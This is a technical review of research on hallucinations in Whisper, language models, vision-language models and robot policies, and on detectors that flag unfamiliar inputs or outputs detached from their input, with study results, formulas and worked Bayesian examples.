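*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper service on 13,140 short segments of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers sent each segment to the service twice, once in April and once in May 2023. A program selected segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said. The researchers read these and confirmed invented passages in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total.

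Most of the surrounding text was accurate. In one segment, a person retelling *Cinderella* stopped after saying that she danced with the prince, and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" More damaging additions appeared in 38% of the hallucinated transcripts, which contained violence, false personal details or a false claim to authority, such as an invented web address. The true hallucination rate was probably higher, since the program would have missed any passage that Whisper invented identically both times.

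The hallucination rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the comparison group. If half of a service's recordings came from each group, a hallucination would raise the probability that the speaker has aphasia only from 50% to about 59%. A single hallucination is therefore nearly useless as a sign of this kind of unfamiliar speech.

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses contribute to hallucinations. On average, 41% of a segment from a person with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for speakers without aphasia. But within each group, this share was only slightly higher in segments with hallucinations than in those without (42.4% against 40.6% for people with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for the others). In a statistical model that also included the number of words and the speaker's background, a rise from 15% to 41% would increase the odds of a hallucination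 by about 28%. Long pauses therefore seem to contribute, but they are a poor predictor of which segments will contain hallucinations.

In December 2023, after an update, Whisper still hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 segments. The researchers found no hallucinations in transcripts of the same segments from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller providers. That comparison favours the competitors, because it used only segments on which Whisper had failed, and a competitor could have failed on some of the other 12,953.

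### Attention heads and encoder features

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the decoder that produce text from noise. Each of the 32 decoder layers in Whisper large-v3 has 20 self-attention heads, which relate the current position to the text already written. The researchers switched off one head number at a time and ran the model on 8,732 clips of city sounds. With all heads on, the model wrote text for 99.97% of the clips, most often just "so". With heads 1, 6 and 11 switched off together, the rate fell to 24.1%, while word error rate on clean audiobooks rose from 2.1% to 3.6%.

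They then trained only these three heads to produce an empty transcript for noise. This reduced the hallucination rate to 15.5% and left the word error rate almost unchanged, at 2.2%. Training the whole decoder the same way nearly eliminated hallucinations but raised the word error rate on speech to 100%.

"Three heads" is a little misleading, since the fine-tuning changed the heads with these numbers in every layer, 96 of 640 in all. Heads with the same number in different layers do not generally have the same function, so a finer search might find a smaller group. The heads also interact, since switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more hallucinations than switching off head 1 alone. The experiments show that some self-attention heads help cause the failure, which fits the idea that the decoder is continuing its own text. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the activity of these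 heads could warn of a hallucination.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, worked on the encoder instead. They used only audio from collections of noise and other sounds, and counted a clip as a hallucination if Whisper's filter failed to reject it. The filter rejects a clip only if the model classifies it as containing no speech and assigns a low probability to the text it produces. The researchers averaged the encoder's vectors over each clip and trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, to predict which clips would pass the filter.

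The separation between the two groups was far from complete, although the paper describes them as linearly separable. For the small version of Whisper, the AUROC averaged 76 across all encoder layers, though later layers did better. A classifier trained on one collection of noise scored 46 on another, slightly worse than guessing.

To change the model's behaviour, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each encoder vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. For Whisper small, the procedure was:

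1. Rewrite the vector from the last encoder layer as 6,144 features, of which 50 are active.
2. Select the 25 features with the largest weights in the classifier.
3. Shift each of them against its weight, by three times its average value.
4. Convert the features back into a vector and pass it to the decoder.

For each selected feature *j*, the shift is

zⱼ′ = zⱼ − 3 · sign(βⱼ) · z̄ⱼ,

where βⱼ is its weight in the classifier and z̄ⱼ its average value. The hallucination rate fell from 72.6% to 14.1%. Word error rate on clean English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.5%, but on one set of Chinese recordings the character error rate rose from 22% to 79%. Aparin and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the autoencoder, which had not been trained on Chinese. The tool for correcting failures on unusual audio thus failed on audio that was unusual for the tool.

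### Unfamiliar input or detached output

The encoder processes the whole recording before the decoder writes the first word. A signal taken from the encoder can therefore describe the recording and help estimate the risk of a hallucination, but it cannot show whether the transcript contains one. Some of Koenecke and colleagues' audio segments led to an invented passage in April or May but not both. If the model did not change between those runs, the encoder produced the same vectors both times, so no score computed from them could have distinguished the transcript with the invented passage from the one without it.

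The encoder contains information about the input that an operator might want. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the encoder of Whisper large-v3. The best classifiers distinguished clean from difficult recordings with 90% accuracy and four English accents with 97%. But a model may transcribe a rare accent well, so an alarm based on these signals would detect a shift in the input without showing that the model could no longer transcribe it reliably.

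Aparin and colleagues' classifier predicted which noises Whisper would treat as speech. All its clips came from non-speech collections, so it could not succeed merely by recognising the absence of speech. The researchers defined hallucination without regard to which words Whisper produced, so the prediction concerns the model's likely response to the input but not the content of that response.

A poor encoder representation can detach a model's output from its input. Glazer and colleagues passed vectors from intermediate encoder layers directly to the decoder. With vectors from layer 26 of 32, Whisper transcribed a sentence beginning "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Qwen2-Audio, which uses the same encoder with a language model as decoder, wrote "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. The researchers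 suspect the phrase comes from a collection of emotional speech. This is close to a constant answer, but the researchers introduced the fault artificially, and unfamiliar speech may not produce similar vectors.

Signals from the decoder can reflect the transcript as well as the audio. Glazer and colleagues used the decoder's vectors to distinguish speech from other sounds with 100% accuracy, even though Whisper had transcribed all the other sounds as coherent words. The vectors therefore contained information that Whisper did not use to suppress its output.

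Jasiński and colleagues tested a decoder signal on the harder problem of detecting invented words in real speech. Their classifier used the decoder's vectors for the whole transcript and reached an AUROC of 85 on the human-labelled earnings calls. The confidence values that Whisper computes for its own filter were almost useless, and a classifier using only the text did badly when it had no human transcript for comparison. The decoder-based classifier detected 59% of single-word hallucinations, and 75% of all hallucinations in recordings longer than eight seconds. It and two other kinds of detector all missed 12% of hallucinations, nearly all of them single inserted words such as "was".

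The detector's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it wrongly flags about 9% of transcripts that contain no hallucinations. If only 1.4% of transcripts contained hallucinations, as in the aphasia study, roughly one in ten flagged transcripts would contain one.

Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, provide the best test of what such a signal does under shift. They studied Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, two language models that accept audio. For each attention head they computed, among other scores, the share of attention on the audio as against the text already written:

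audio ratio = attention on audio / (attention on audio + attention on text already written)

The researchers trained a classifier on these scores, using speeches from the European Parliament. They then applied it to CallHome, a collection of noisier telephone conversations in which a program had labeled hallucinations by comparing outputs with human transcripts.

| Model and recordings | Labelled as hallucinations | Flagged by the classifier | Flags that were correct |
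|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, parliament | 1.1–5.7%, by language | 3.6% | 52% |
| Qwen2-Audio, telephone | 20.6% | 76.0% | 26% |
| Voxtral-3B, parliament | 1.1–6.3%, by language | 3.2% | 65% |
| Voxtral-3B, telephone | 15.8% | 32.8% | 37% |

Waldendorf and colleagues blame the false alarms for Qwen2-Audio mainly on a badly placed threshold. They point out that the detector's area under the precision-recall curve, the average precision over all levels of recall, was about as high on the telephone calls (0.61) as on the speeches (0.58). But random guessing would score roughly the share of hallucinations, which is about 0.21 for the calls and 0.03 for the speeches, so a similar score is less impressive on the calls. The model's average uncertainty about its own words, which needs no training, scored 0.67 on the calls.

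The attention patterns evidently changed with the recordings even when the transcripts were still based on the audio. An operator who saw the share of flagged transcripts jump from under 4% to 76% would be right to conclude that something about the audio had changed, although about three quarters of the flagged transcripts would not be hallucinations.

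## Tests in language and vision-language models

Summaries, answers to questions and robot movements depend less on their input than translations and transcripts do. A good summary leaves out most of the article, and a good answer may use facts that the model learned in training. So even when nothing is wrong, outputs in these tasks are more likely to depend only weakly on the input.

Most of the research tests faithfulness, meaning whether an output agrees with the input. These tests can show that a detector finds unsupported statements. To connect those statements with distribution shift, a test must also vary how familiar the input is to the model.

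### Summaries that misuse their source

Onyshchuk and colleagues applied their optimal-transport scores, which had worked well on fully detached translations, to summaries of news articles. They took 558 examples each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, labeled for whether the summary is faithful to its article. They measured how concentrated the cross-attention of T5-base, an encoder-decoder model, was on these articles.

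The reported metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries that a detector flags and the share of faithful ones that it passes. About 90% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries are faithful, so a detector that flagged nothing would be right about 90% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in T5-base | 57.2% | 57.6% | 57.4% |
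| Attention in Flan-T5-large | 55.6% | 61.4% | 58.5% |
| MiniCheck | 69.9% | 74.3% | 72.1% |

MiniCheck is a model other researchers trained to check claims against documents. The attention scores are probably too high, because Onyshchuk and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the test examples. A classifier they fitted to attention features from CNN/DailyMail scored 44.2% on XSum, which is worse than guessing. CNN/DailyMail summaries mostly copy from the article, while XSum summaries rephrase it heavily, and this difference may change what normal attention looks like.

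They explain the poor results by distinguishing retrieval failure, in which the model does not draw on the source, from content misuse, in which it draws on the right passage but distorts it. Suppose an article reports that a company closed its York office and moved 200 jobs to Leeds. A model could attend to exactly the right words and still write that Leeds lost 200 jobs, an error that a score based on where the model attends cannot detect.

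The explanation fits the translation results, where the same scores detected strongly detached outputs much less well than fully detached ones. However, Onyshchuk and colleagues did not test it directly, because they did not sort the unfaithful summaries by type of failure. The move from CNN/DailyMail to XSum was a shift for the classifier, but they did not establish that XSum was less familiar to T5, so the result shows how well the detector transfers but not whether unfaithful summaries indicate unfamiliar articles.

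### One stream of attention

Many large language models, including the Llama family, have only a decoder. The instructions, any supplied documents, the question and the answer so far form a single sequence, and each attention head divides its weight across the whole sequence. These models have no separate cross-attention, so researchers have to decide which tokens count as the source.

Attention to the source can also understate how much a model uses it. If a model copies a name from a document into its answer, later tokens can attend to the copy, which counts as attention to the model's own text even though the name came from the document. Attention can overstate use of the source when the source includes the first token of the prompt, which often attracts attention without supplying much information. A model that ignores the document may then appear to use it heavily.

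A different problem is that a model can answer correctly from stored knowledge while depending little on its input. Better measurement would not solve this. If a user supplies the accounts of a company in Lyon and asks which country the company is in, the model can correctly answer "France" from memory, and removing most of the document would hardly change the answer. So low dependence on a document is suspicious only if the task requires information from it.

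### Attention to the context

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compared attention to the supplied context with attention to the text already generated. For each head at each step, they computed

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new)),

where A is the average attention per token. Suppose 1,000 context tokens share 0.6 of the attention and 50 generated tokens share 0.4. The averages are 0.0006 and 0.008, so the ratio is 0.07. If the answer grew to 500 tokens and the shares stayed the same, the ratio would rise to 0.43. A threshold for a single head would therefore have to allow for length.

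The researchers trained a linear classifier on the ratios from all 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B Chat. The model wrote 1,000 news summaries and answered 2,655 questions about supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages, and its judgments matched human ones in 97% of a small sample. The table gives the classifier's AUROC on the task it was trained on and on the other task.

| Text to classify | Training task | Same task | Other task |
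|---|---|---|---|
| Passages already marked off | Questions | 91.2 | 85.3 |
| Passages already marked off | Summaries | 88.8 | 82.0 |
| Windows of eight tokens | Questions | 87.1 | 66.1 |
| Windows of eight tokens | Summaries | 85.3 | 66.0 |

The windows are more realistic because, in use, nobody marks the suspicious passages in advance. A classifier that used the model's hidden vectors instead of its attention did better on the task it was trained on, with an AUROC of 95–97 on windows, but fell to 58–59 on the other task. The lookback ratios transferred better but still lost most of their usefulness.

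For some heads, a higher ratio of attention to the context meant hallucination was more likely. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the answer consistent with itself. The classifier therefore learns which attention patterns accompany errors in a particular model.

Such patterns do not carry over easily to other models. To apply the classifier to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Chuang and colleagues had to map its attention heads onto those of the smaller model. With marked passages and a change of task, the transferred classifier had an AUROC of 74–78, compared with 84 for one trained on the larger model.

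Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, found a more serious failure when they used six models from several families, training each detector on five and testing it on the sixth. Detectors using lookback ratios had an average AUROC of 51.5, close to guessing. On one hallucinated token, the ratios of heads in the same positions in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B had a correlation of only 0.04. A head's position is evidently a poor guide to its function in another model.

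LEMON, the paper's own detector, gives the same result however the heads within a layer are numbered. It scored 67.8 or 69.4, depending on the version, compared with 59.8 for the models' token probabilities. On ten further models that answered questions from memory, it averaged about 67.5, compared with 53.8 for token probabilities. Those models had no source document, so LEMON must detect something broader than a failure to use the input.

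One study tested detectors on a new task, and the other on new models. Neither compared inputs familiar to the monitored model with unfamiliar ones, so they provide evidence about faithfulness and the detectors' own robustness.

### Removing or replacing the documents

Another way to measure dependence is to change the context and see how the model's predictions change. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, applied the log-ratio measure to finished answers. A scoring model computed the probability of each sentence with and without the supplied documents, and the method treated a sentence as suspect if the difference was small.

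The table gives AUROC for detecting unsupported sentences with a 14-billion-parameter scoring model. RAGTruth contains summaries, data descriptions and answers to questions. TofuEval contains meeting summaries, and RAGBench contains short answers.

| Detector | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio for each sentence | 74.5 | 70.0 | 60.3 |
| Log-ratio for the whole answer | 69.0 | 66.8 | 53.5 |
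| MiniCheck | 83.1 | 78.8 | 64.7 |
| Language model as judge | 85.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 |

Scoring each sentence separately helped on all three. Bouke attributes the weak result on RAGBench mainly to the scoring model's stored knowledge. Most of the questions concern medical research, and if the model can answer from memory, removing the document only slightly lowers the probability of a correct sentence. Bouke also had to shorten about a quarter of the contexts, which may have removed some of the evidence.

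The measure can detect some misuse of the source as well as neglect of it. A version with several additional features detected contradictions of the documents (AUROC 77.7) about as well as unsupported details (77.0). This makes sense because the correct document gives little support to a sentence that contradicts it. But the document can still make a false sentence on the right topic more probable, so the measure can miss it.

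None of Bouke's scoring models wrote the answers, so the method is an external detector and cannot show whether the model that wrote them used the documents.

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, mainly had each model check its own answers. They replaced the retrieved documents with random ones and compared the model's predictions for the next token. Their distance takes account of similarity between words. With the settings they used, it simplifies to

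context use = ½ ‖m − m′‖²,

where m and m′ are the average vectors of the predicted token with the retrieved and the random documents, after scaling every token's vector to length 1. Suppose "rose" has the vector (1, 0) and "fell" has (0, 1). If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 with the retrieved documents but 0.5 each with random ones, context use is 0.16. If the second word were instead "climbed", with the more similar vector (0.8, 0.6), the same change in probabilities would give only 0.03.

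The detector combines this distance with a score for stored knowledge, which is high if the model's prediction settles only in the later layers. It treats low context use and high use of stored knowledge as suspect. Its AUROC exceeded 90 on HalluRAG, a set of answers based on retrieved documents.

Yeh and colleagues also checked whether the scores measure what they are meant to measure. As expected, context use was higher when the model had received documents than when it had not, and higher for summaries than for answers to questions. The differences were statistically significant, but with more than 65,000 tokens even a small difference would be significant.

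The method assumes that the documents are relevant and sufficient. Yeh and colleagues report that it still works when they relax this assumption, but the assumption affects how to interpret a low score. If a retrieval system receives questions on a new subject and finds irrelevant documents, a good model should ignore them. Low context use would then accompany a distribution shift but would be the right response to the shift.

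*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combined similar signals from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on questions about financial reports. One signal was how closely each answer sentence matched the passage that an attention head attended to most. Another was how much the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's stored knowledge, changed its predictions. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 74.7% on the small model's own answers and 75.4% on answers by GPT-4.1 mini, where recall was 94% but precision was only 63%.

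The small model's signals worked about equally well on another model's answers, so they probably reflect how an answer relates to the document more than how the answering model produced it. The studies by Bouke, by Yeh and colleagues, and by Tan and colleagues measured only faithfulness. None compared context use on familiar subjects with context use on unfamiliar ones.

### Questions about images that are not there

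Experiments on vision-language models, which accept both images and text, often change the input more drastically. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sent them without any image to models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They counted a response as a mirage if it described the missing image without expressing doubt. On average, the models did this for more than 60% of the questions. With the additional instructions common in benchmark tests, most did so for 90–100%.

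When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it named diseases more often than it described a normal result or declined to answer, and urgent conditions such as melanoma and heart attack were among its most common diagnoses. One possible reason is that published medical images tend to show disease.

A mirage can also contain the right answer. On six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average when they received no images. Guessing explains part of this, since a model that normally scores 70% on four-option questions would keep about 36% of its accuracy by choosing at random. The rest must come from clues in the questions, knowledge of the subject or familiarity with the benchmark. GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess, so deliberate guessing doesn't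 fully explain its accuracy when it wasn't told.

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for six smaller open models. On questions taken from existing benchmarks, accuracy was 40–69% with the image and 5–9% without it. Accuracy also fell below 10% on harder questions written for the same images. The two studies used different models and questions, and neither isolates the cause of the difference. Singla and colleagues also counted correct answers rather than mirages, so their results don't distinguish a confident description of a nonexistent image from a refusal. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports accuracies of 57–94% with images and 49–60% without them, or with a plain grey image for models that require one.

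Asadi and colleagues propose testing a model by comparing its outputs with and without the image. This would expose a model that never uses its images. It is less useful for judging a single answer, because an answer that can be predicted from the question will depend little on the image, even if the image is familiar and the model handles it well.

### Why training permits this

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training objective. Let A be the answer, V the image and Q the question. If L(Q) is the lowest possible average loss for a model that ignores the image, and L(Q, V) is the lowest for one that uses it, then

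L(Q) − L(Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the image adds to what the question already reveals about the answer. If seeing the image raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.8 to 0.9 on every question, a model that ignored the image would have a training loss only log(0.9 / 0.8), or 0.12 nats per question, higher than a model that used it.

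When a model ignores the image, its fallback answer is much like the optimal constant solution of Kang, Setlur and colleagues, except that it varies with the question. Ordinary training also includes no examples with missing or mismatched images, so it doesn't teach the model to decline to answer in those cases.

Ahmed and colleagues tested ten models on 1,000 questions, each shown with its proper image and with three invalid ones. A language model judged the responses to the invalid images and classed 45–88% of them as mirages, depending on the model tested. These rates are probably too high, because human labelers agreed with only about 60% of the mirage classifications that were checked. The researchers then trained the models to decline to answer when the image was blank or wrong. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model with the lowest initial mirage rate.

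| Image shown | Mirages before | Mirages after |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image from the same domain | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Wrong image from another domain | 23.7% | 3.5% |

This experiment does vary the distribution, and it supports the first inference for an extreme kind of shift. It also suggests that a small mismatch is harder for a model to recognise than a large one, and hidden shifts are likely to be the less obvious kind. If the pattern across domains holds for X-rays, a chest X-ray of the wrong patient would lead to more mirages than an unrelated picture.

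The training also raised the share of questions with valid images that the model declined to answer, from 2.6% to 14.8%. Blurring valid images increased its refusals too, in one version from 22% to 75%. An operator could treat such refusals as a warning, like the "I don't know" answers that Kang, Wallace and colleagues trained a language model to give. But a developer has to create this fallback deliberately. When Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned the same model only on valid images, its mirage rate rose from 45% to 96%.

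A separate check of the input prevented mirages about as well as retraining the model. SigLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, reduced mirages to 6.0% while rejecting 26% of valid inputs. The retrained model also reached 6.0% and rejected 29% of valid inputs, but it answered more of the valid questions correctly. An operator may therefore not need the output to detect blank or badly mismatched images.

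Mirages may also have more than one cause. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to recognise mirages from the internal activations of two open models. The paper distinguishes answers based on clues in the text from answers based on false visual content that the model constructs internally. In the second case, a monitor might detect plenty of activity in the model's visual representations. Because the classifiers were trained to recognise mirages, their success does not show that they could recognise an unfamiliar image.

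### Altered and blurred images

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, edited parts of images, rather than removing whole images, to find out which parts affect a model's answers. They asked open models whether an object was present, then replaced that object in the image with an unrelated one. The correct answer changed from yes to no, but the models still answered yes in 27–63% of cases.

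These answers still depended on the image. Without any image, accuracy fell to about chance. After the replacement, the difference log p(yes) − log p(no) was higher than with no image, so the rest of the scene was still pushing the model towards yes. A baseball field, for example, makes a glove likely even after someone has edited the glove out. This is closer to misusing the input than to ignoring it, and a measure of overall dependence on the input would probably miss it.

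Lan and colleagues also offered the models "unknown" as an answer. When random noise made up 75% of the image, Gemma 3 12B chose "unknown" in 78% of cases and Qwen3-VL-32B in 81%. Neither chose it when there was no image. Most of the other models rarely chose it under any condition. A model's answers may therefore clearly reveal one kind of bad input but not another.

*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested eleven open models on pictures of varying quality that contradicted what a model would expect. Blurring a picture made the models rely on it less, whether their expectation was weak or strong. Degrading the object that contradicted the expectation could change the answer, while degrading an equal area elsewhere did not.

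This is direct evidence that degrading an input can reduce its influence on current kinds of model. However, a blurred picture contains less information, so it makes sense for a model to rely on it less. Like the vague prompts that Liu, Arora and colleagues used, the blurring changed how informative the input was, not how familiar it was.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The instruction is the input most likely to lose its influence, because the scene often reveals the task. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. The tasks and scenes closely resembled those in training. The result shows that a robot could do almost as well without reading the instruction,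 but it does not show that the normally trained model ignored it.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes more direct cases. One robot model had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the model made almost the same movements. When they removed the bottle, it still reached for where the bottle usually stood. These examples show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

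In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name another valid object, an arbitrary noun or something unrelated. They tested several models in simulation and on real robots. The changes affected performance and the models' intermediate predictions of the next action. But their attention analysis suggested that the instruction's words contributed only weakly to the final action. A monitor that checked only whether the instruction was represented inside the model would therefore overestimate the instruction's influence on the robot.

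Jiang and colleagues varied the instruction and kept the scene the same, as in the test with the meaningless string. Removing the bottle changed the scene, and the robot visibly failed because it moved as before. A measure of how much the robot's movements depended on the instruction would probably not have detected this change, because the robot was already ignoring the instruction when the bottle was there and the task went well.

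## From a score to a warning

Some detectors directly measure how unfamiliar an input is. Researchers have tested them on known shifts in summarisation and translation, and a detachment score would have to beat those results.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, measured unfamiliarity with the model's own encoder. Their method has four steps:

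1. Average the vectors from the last encoder layer over all the input tokens, which gives one vector z for the whole input.
2. Do the same for at least 10,000 training inputs, and calculate the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the results.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of the new input from the training inputs, (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).
4. Compute the same distance from a broad collection of web text, and subtract it.

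The covariance makes a deviation count more in directions where the training inputs vary little. If two uncorrelated directions have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 in the first and 2²/0.25 = 16 in the second. The method also works on the decoder's vectors, where it measures how unusual the output is.

Ren and colleagues tested a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC articles. The input distance separated these articles almost perfectly from Reddit stories and casual dialogues, with an AUROC above 99, but less well from CNN and Daily Mail articles, with an AUROC of 83. The output distance reached 96 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The model's confidence scored only 42 on them, which means it tended to be higher for these unfamiliar articles than for BBC ones. Human ratings of the summaries, out of 1, fell from 0.70 for the BBC to 0.62 for CNN and the Daily Mail,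 0.45 for Reddit and 0.38 for dialogues.

Some of the bad summaries were fully detached from their articles. For an article about a man who fled from the police into a creek in his underwear, the model wrote "All images are copyrighted." It wrote the same sentence for an article about a potato crisp shaped like a skull. Ren and colleagues call this a common failure on CNN articles but do not report how often it happened. A score that combined the output distance with the model's confidence ranked these two summaries among the three most suspect in the CNN and Daily Mail collection.

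Their translation experiment shows more clearly what unfamiliarity can predict. They trained an English–French model and tested it on nine collections of text from other sources. In the table, AUROC measures how well the input distance separates each collection from familiar text. BLEURT is an automatic quality score that compares a translation with a reference. The last column gives Kendall's τ, the rank correlation between familiarity and translation quality within each collection. It is 1 if the more familiar of two sentences always has the better translation, and 0 if there is no relation.

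| Test text | AUROC | Average BLEURT | τ within the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (held-out) | – | 0.674 | 0.15 |
| Law | 38.9 | 0.781 | 0.20 |
| News, 2014 | 79.8 | 0.731 | 0.09 |
| News discussions, test set | 86.3 | 0.671 | 0.12 |
| News discussions, development set | 86.6 | 0.664 | 0.05 |
| Medicine | 84.0 | 0.643 | 0.01 |
| IT | 95.9 | 0.588 | −0.06 |
| Reddit comments | 94.3 | 0.565 | 0.08 |
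| Subtitles | 96.9 | 0.552 | 0.10 |
| Koran | 95.7 | 0.491 | −0.07 |

Unfamiliarity is a good predictor of which collections the model translates badly. Ranking the nine unfamiliar collections by AUROC and by BLEURT gives almost opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.87. But unfamiliarity predicts almost nothing about quality within a collection, so the distance can identify a kind of text that the model translates badly but not the individual sentences it will get wrong. The correlation between shift and hallucination in speech recognition had the same limitation.

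Two of the collections show that unfamiliar text isn't always difficult to translate. The detector usually flagged the 2014 news as different from the training text, yet the model translated it better than familiar text by this measure. The detector did worse than guessing on law, which the model translated best. Law also shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other collection did. An operator who wanted to know about every shift would count law as a miss, but one who cared about bad translations would be spared needless warnings.

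*Rainproof* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) examines how quality changes when a system refuses the inputs that a detector flags. The detector needs only the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token. One version measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution. The other averages them over the whole output and finds the most similar average among familiar examples. For both, Darrin and colleagues chose a threshold that rejected up to 20% of familiar inputs, which is a lot for a public service to refuse.

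The first version worked well for closely related languages, such as Catalan text given to a model for Spanish. It rejected 83% of the unfamiliar inputs, and the average BLEU of the rest rose from 18.3 to 33.6. On new subject matter, the second version rejected 63% of the unfamiliar inputs, but the average BLEU of the rest fell from 43.3 to 37.4 because it had mostly rejected sentences that the model translated well. The model scored 46.9 on familiar text, so the new subjects had done little harm to its translations.

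Later detectors have improved on the distance method, though unevenly. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that averaging over tokens can hide what is unusual about a text. Suppose every familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0). Their detector learns which tokens to weight most heavily. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, it accepted only 4.7% of unfamiliar ones in summarisation, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method they tested. In translation it still accepted 70%. They measured how well it recognises unfamiliar text, but not whether the outputs were poor.

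A comparison with the 2022 results also shows that a signal can be unstable. Both teams trained a standard Transformer on the same English–French collection and tested whether its confidence could identify IT text as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 34 for Ren and colleagues and 91 for Hofmann and colleagues. Ren's team trained its model for two million steps and Hofmann's for 100,000, but neither study establishes whether this explains the difference.

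### Unfamiliar or out of scope

It is hard even to define which inputs are unfamiliar to a large language model. Developers rarely publish the training data, which covers a vast range of text and is introduced over several phases of training. When Darrin and colleagues treated German as the unfamiliar language for BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with no specific training in German, detectors of all kinds reached an AUROC of only 50–71.

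*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether distance could identify bad answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Distance computed from vectors averaged over a whole text mostly did no better than random selection. Measuring each output token separately and comparing it only with tokens from good answers worked better. Restricting the comparison to good answers made a large difference, so distance from good answers seems more useful than distance from familiar text in general.

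This agrees with a wider criticism of unfamiliarity detectors. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such detectors measure uncertainty or unusual internal features, which are different from being outside the training distribution, and that larger models and more data do not fix this. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose judging a monitor by the errors it catches. In their experiments, ranking monitors by how well they recognised unfamiliar inputs did not identify the one that was best at catching errors.

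Out-of-model-scope detection checks whether an input falls within a model's scope, which two papers describe differently. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes scope as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate, which is nearly the same as its competent regime. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term for something closer to detachment. For a system that helps aircraft land by camera, it treats an input as out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features its output normally relies on. An image can fail this test even if it looks ordinary and the network gives a confident answer.

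A detachment score has two advantages over a distance from the training data. It does not require access to that data, and it should ignore a shift that the model handles well. Whether it gives a usable warning depends on how often it is wrong.

### What one flag is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a detached output came from unfamiliar input. It is easiest to use with odds, the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs:

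odds after = odds before × (rate on unfamiliar input / rate on familiar input)

At Wang and Sennrich's rates of 33% and 1%, a known hallucination multiplies the odds that the input is unfamiliar by 33. If 1% of traffic is unfamiliar, the probability rises to 25%, as in the earlier example. If 10% is unfamiliar, the odds rise from 1:9 to 33:9, a probability of 79%. An output that is not detached multiplies the odds by 0.67/0.99, or 0.68, so it is only weak evidence that the input is familiar.

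This assumes that somebody has read the output and confirmed the hallucination, but a detector makes mistakes. For fully detached outputs, the attention-based detector of Guerreiro and colleagues had a false positive rate of 3.56% at 90% recall. Among a million outputs of which 1,000 are fully detached, it would catch 900 and wrongly flag about 35,600 others, so only about one flag in 41 would be correct.

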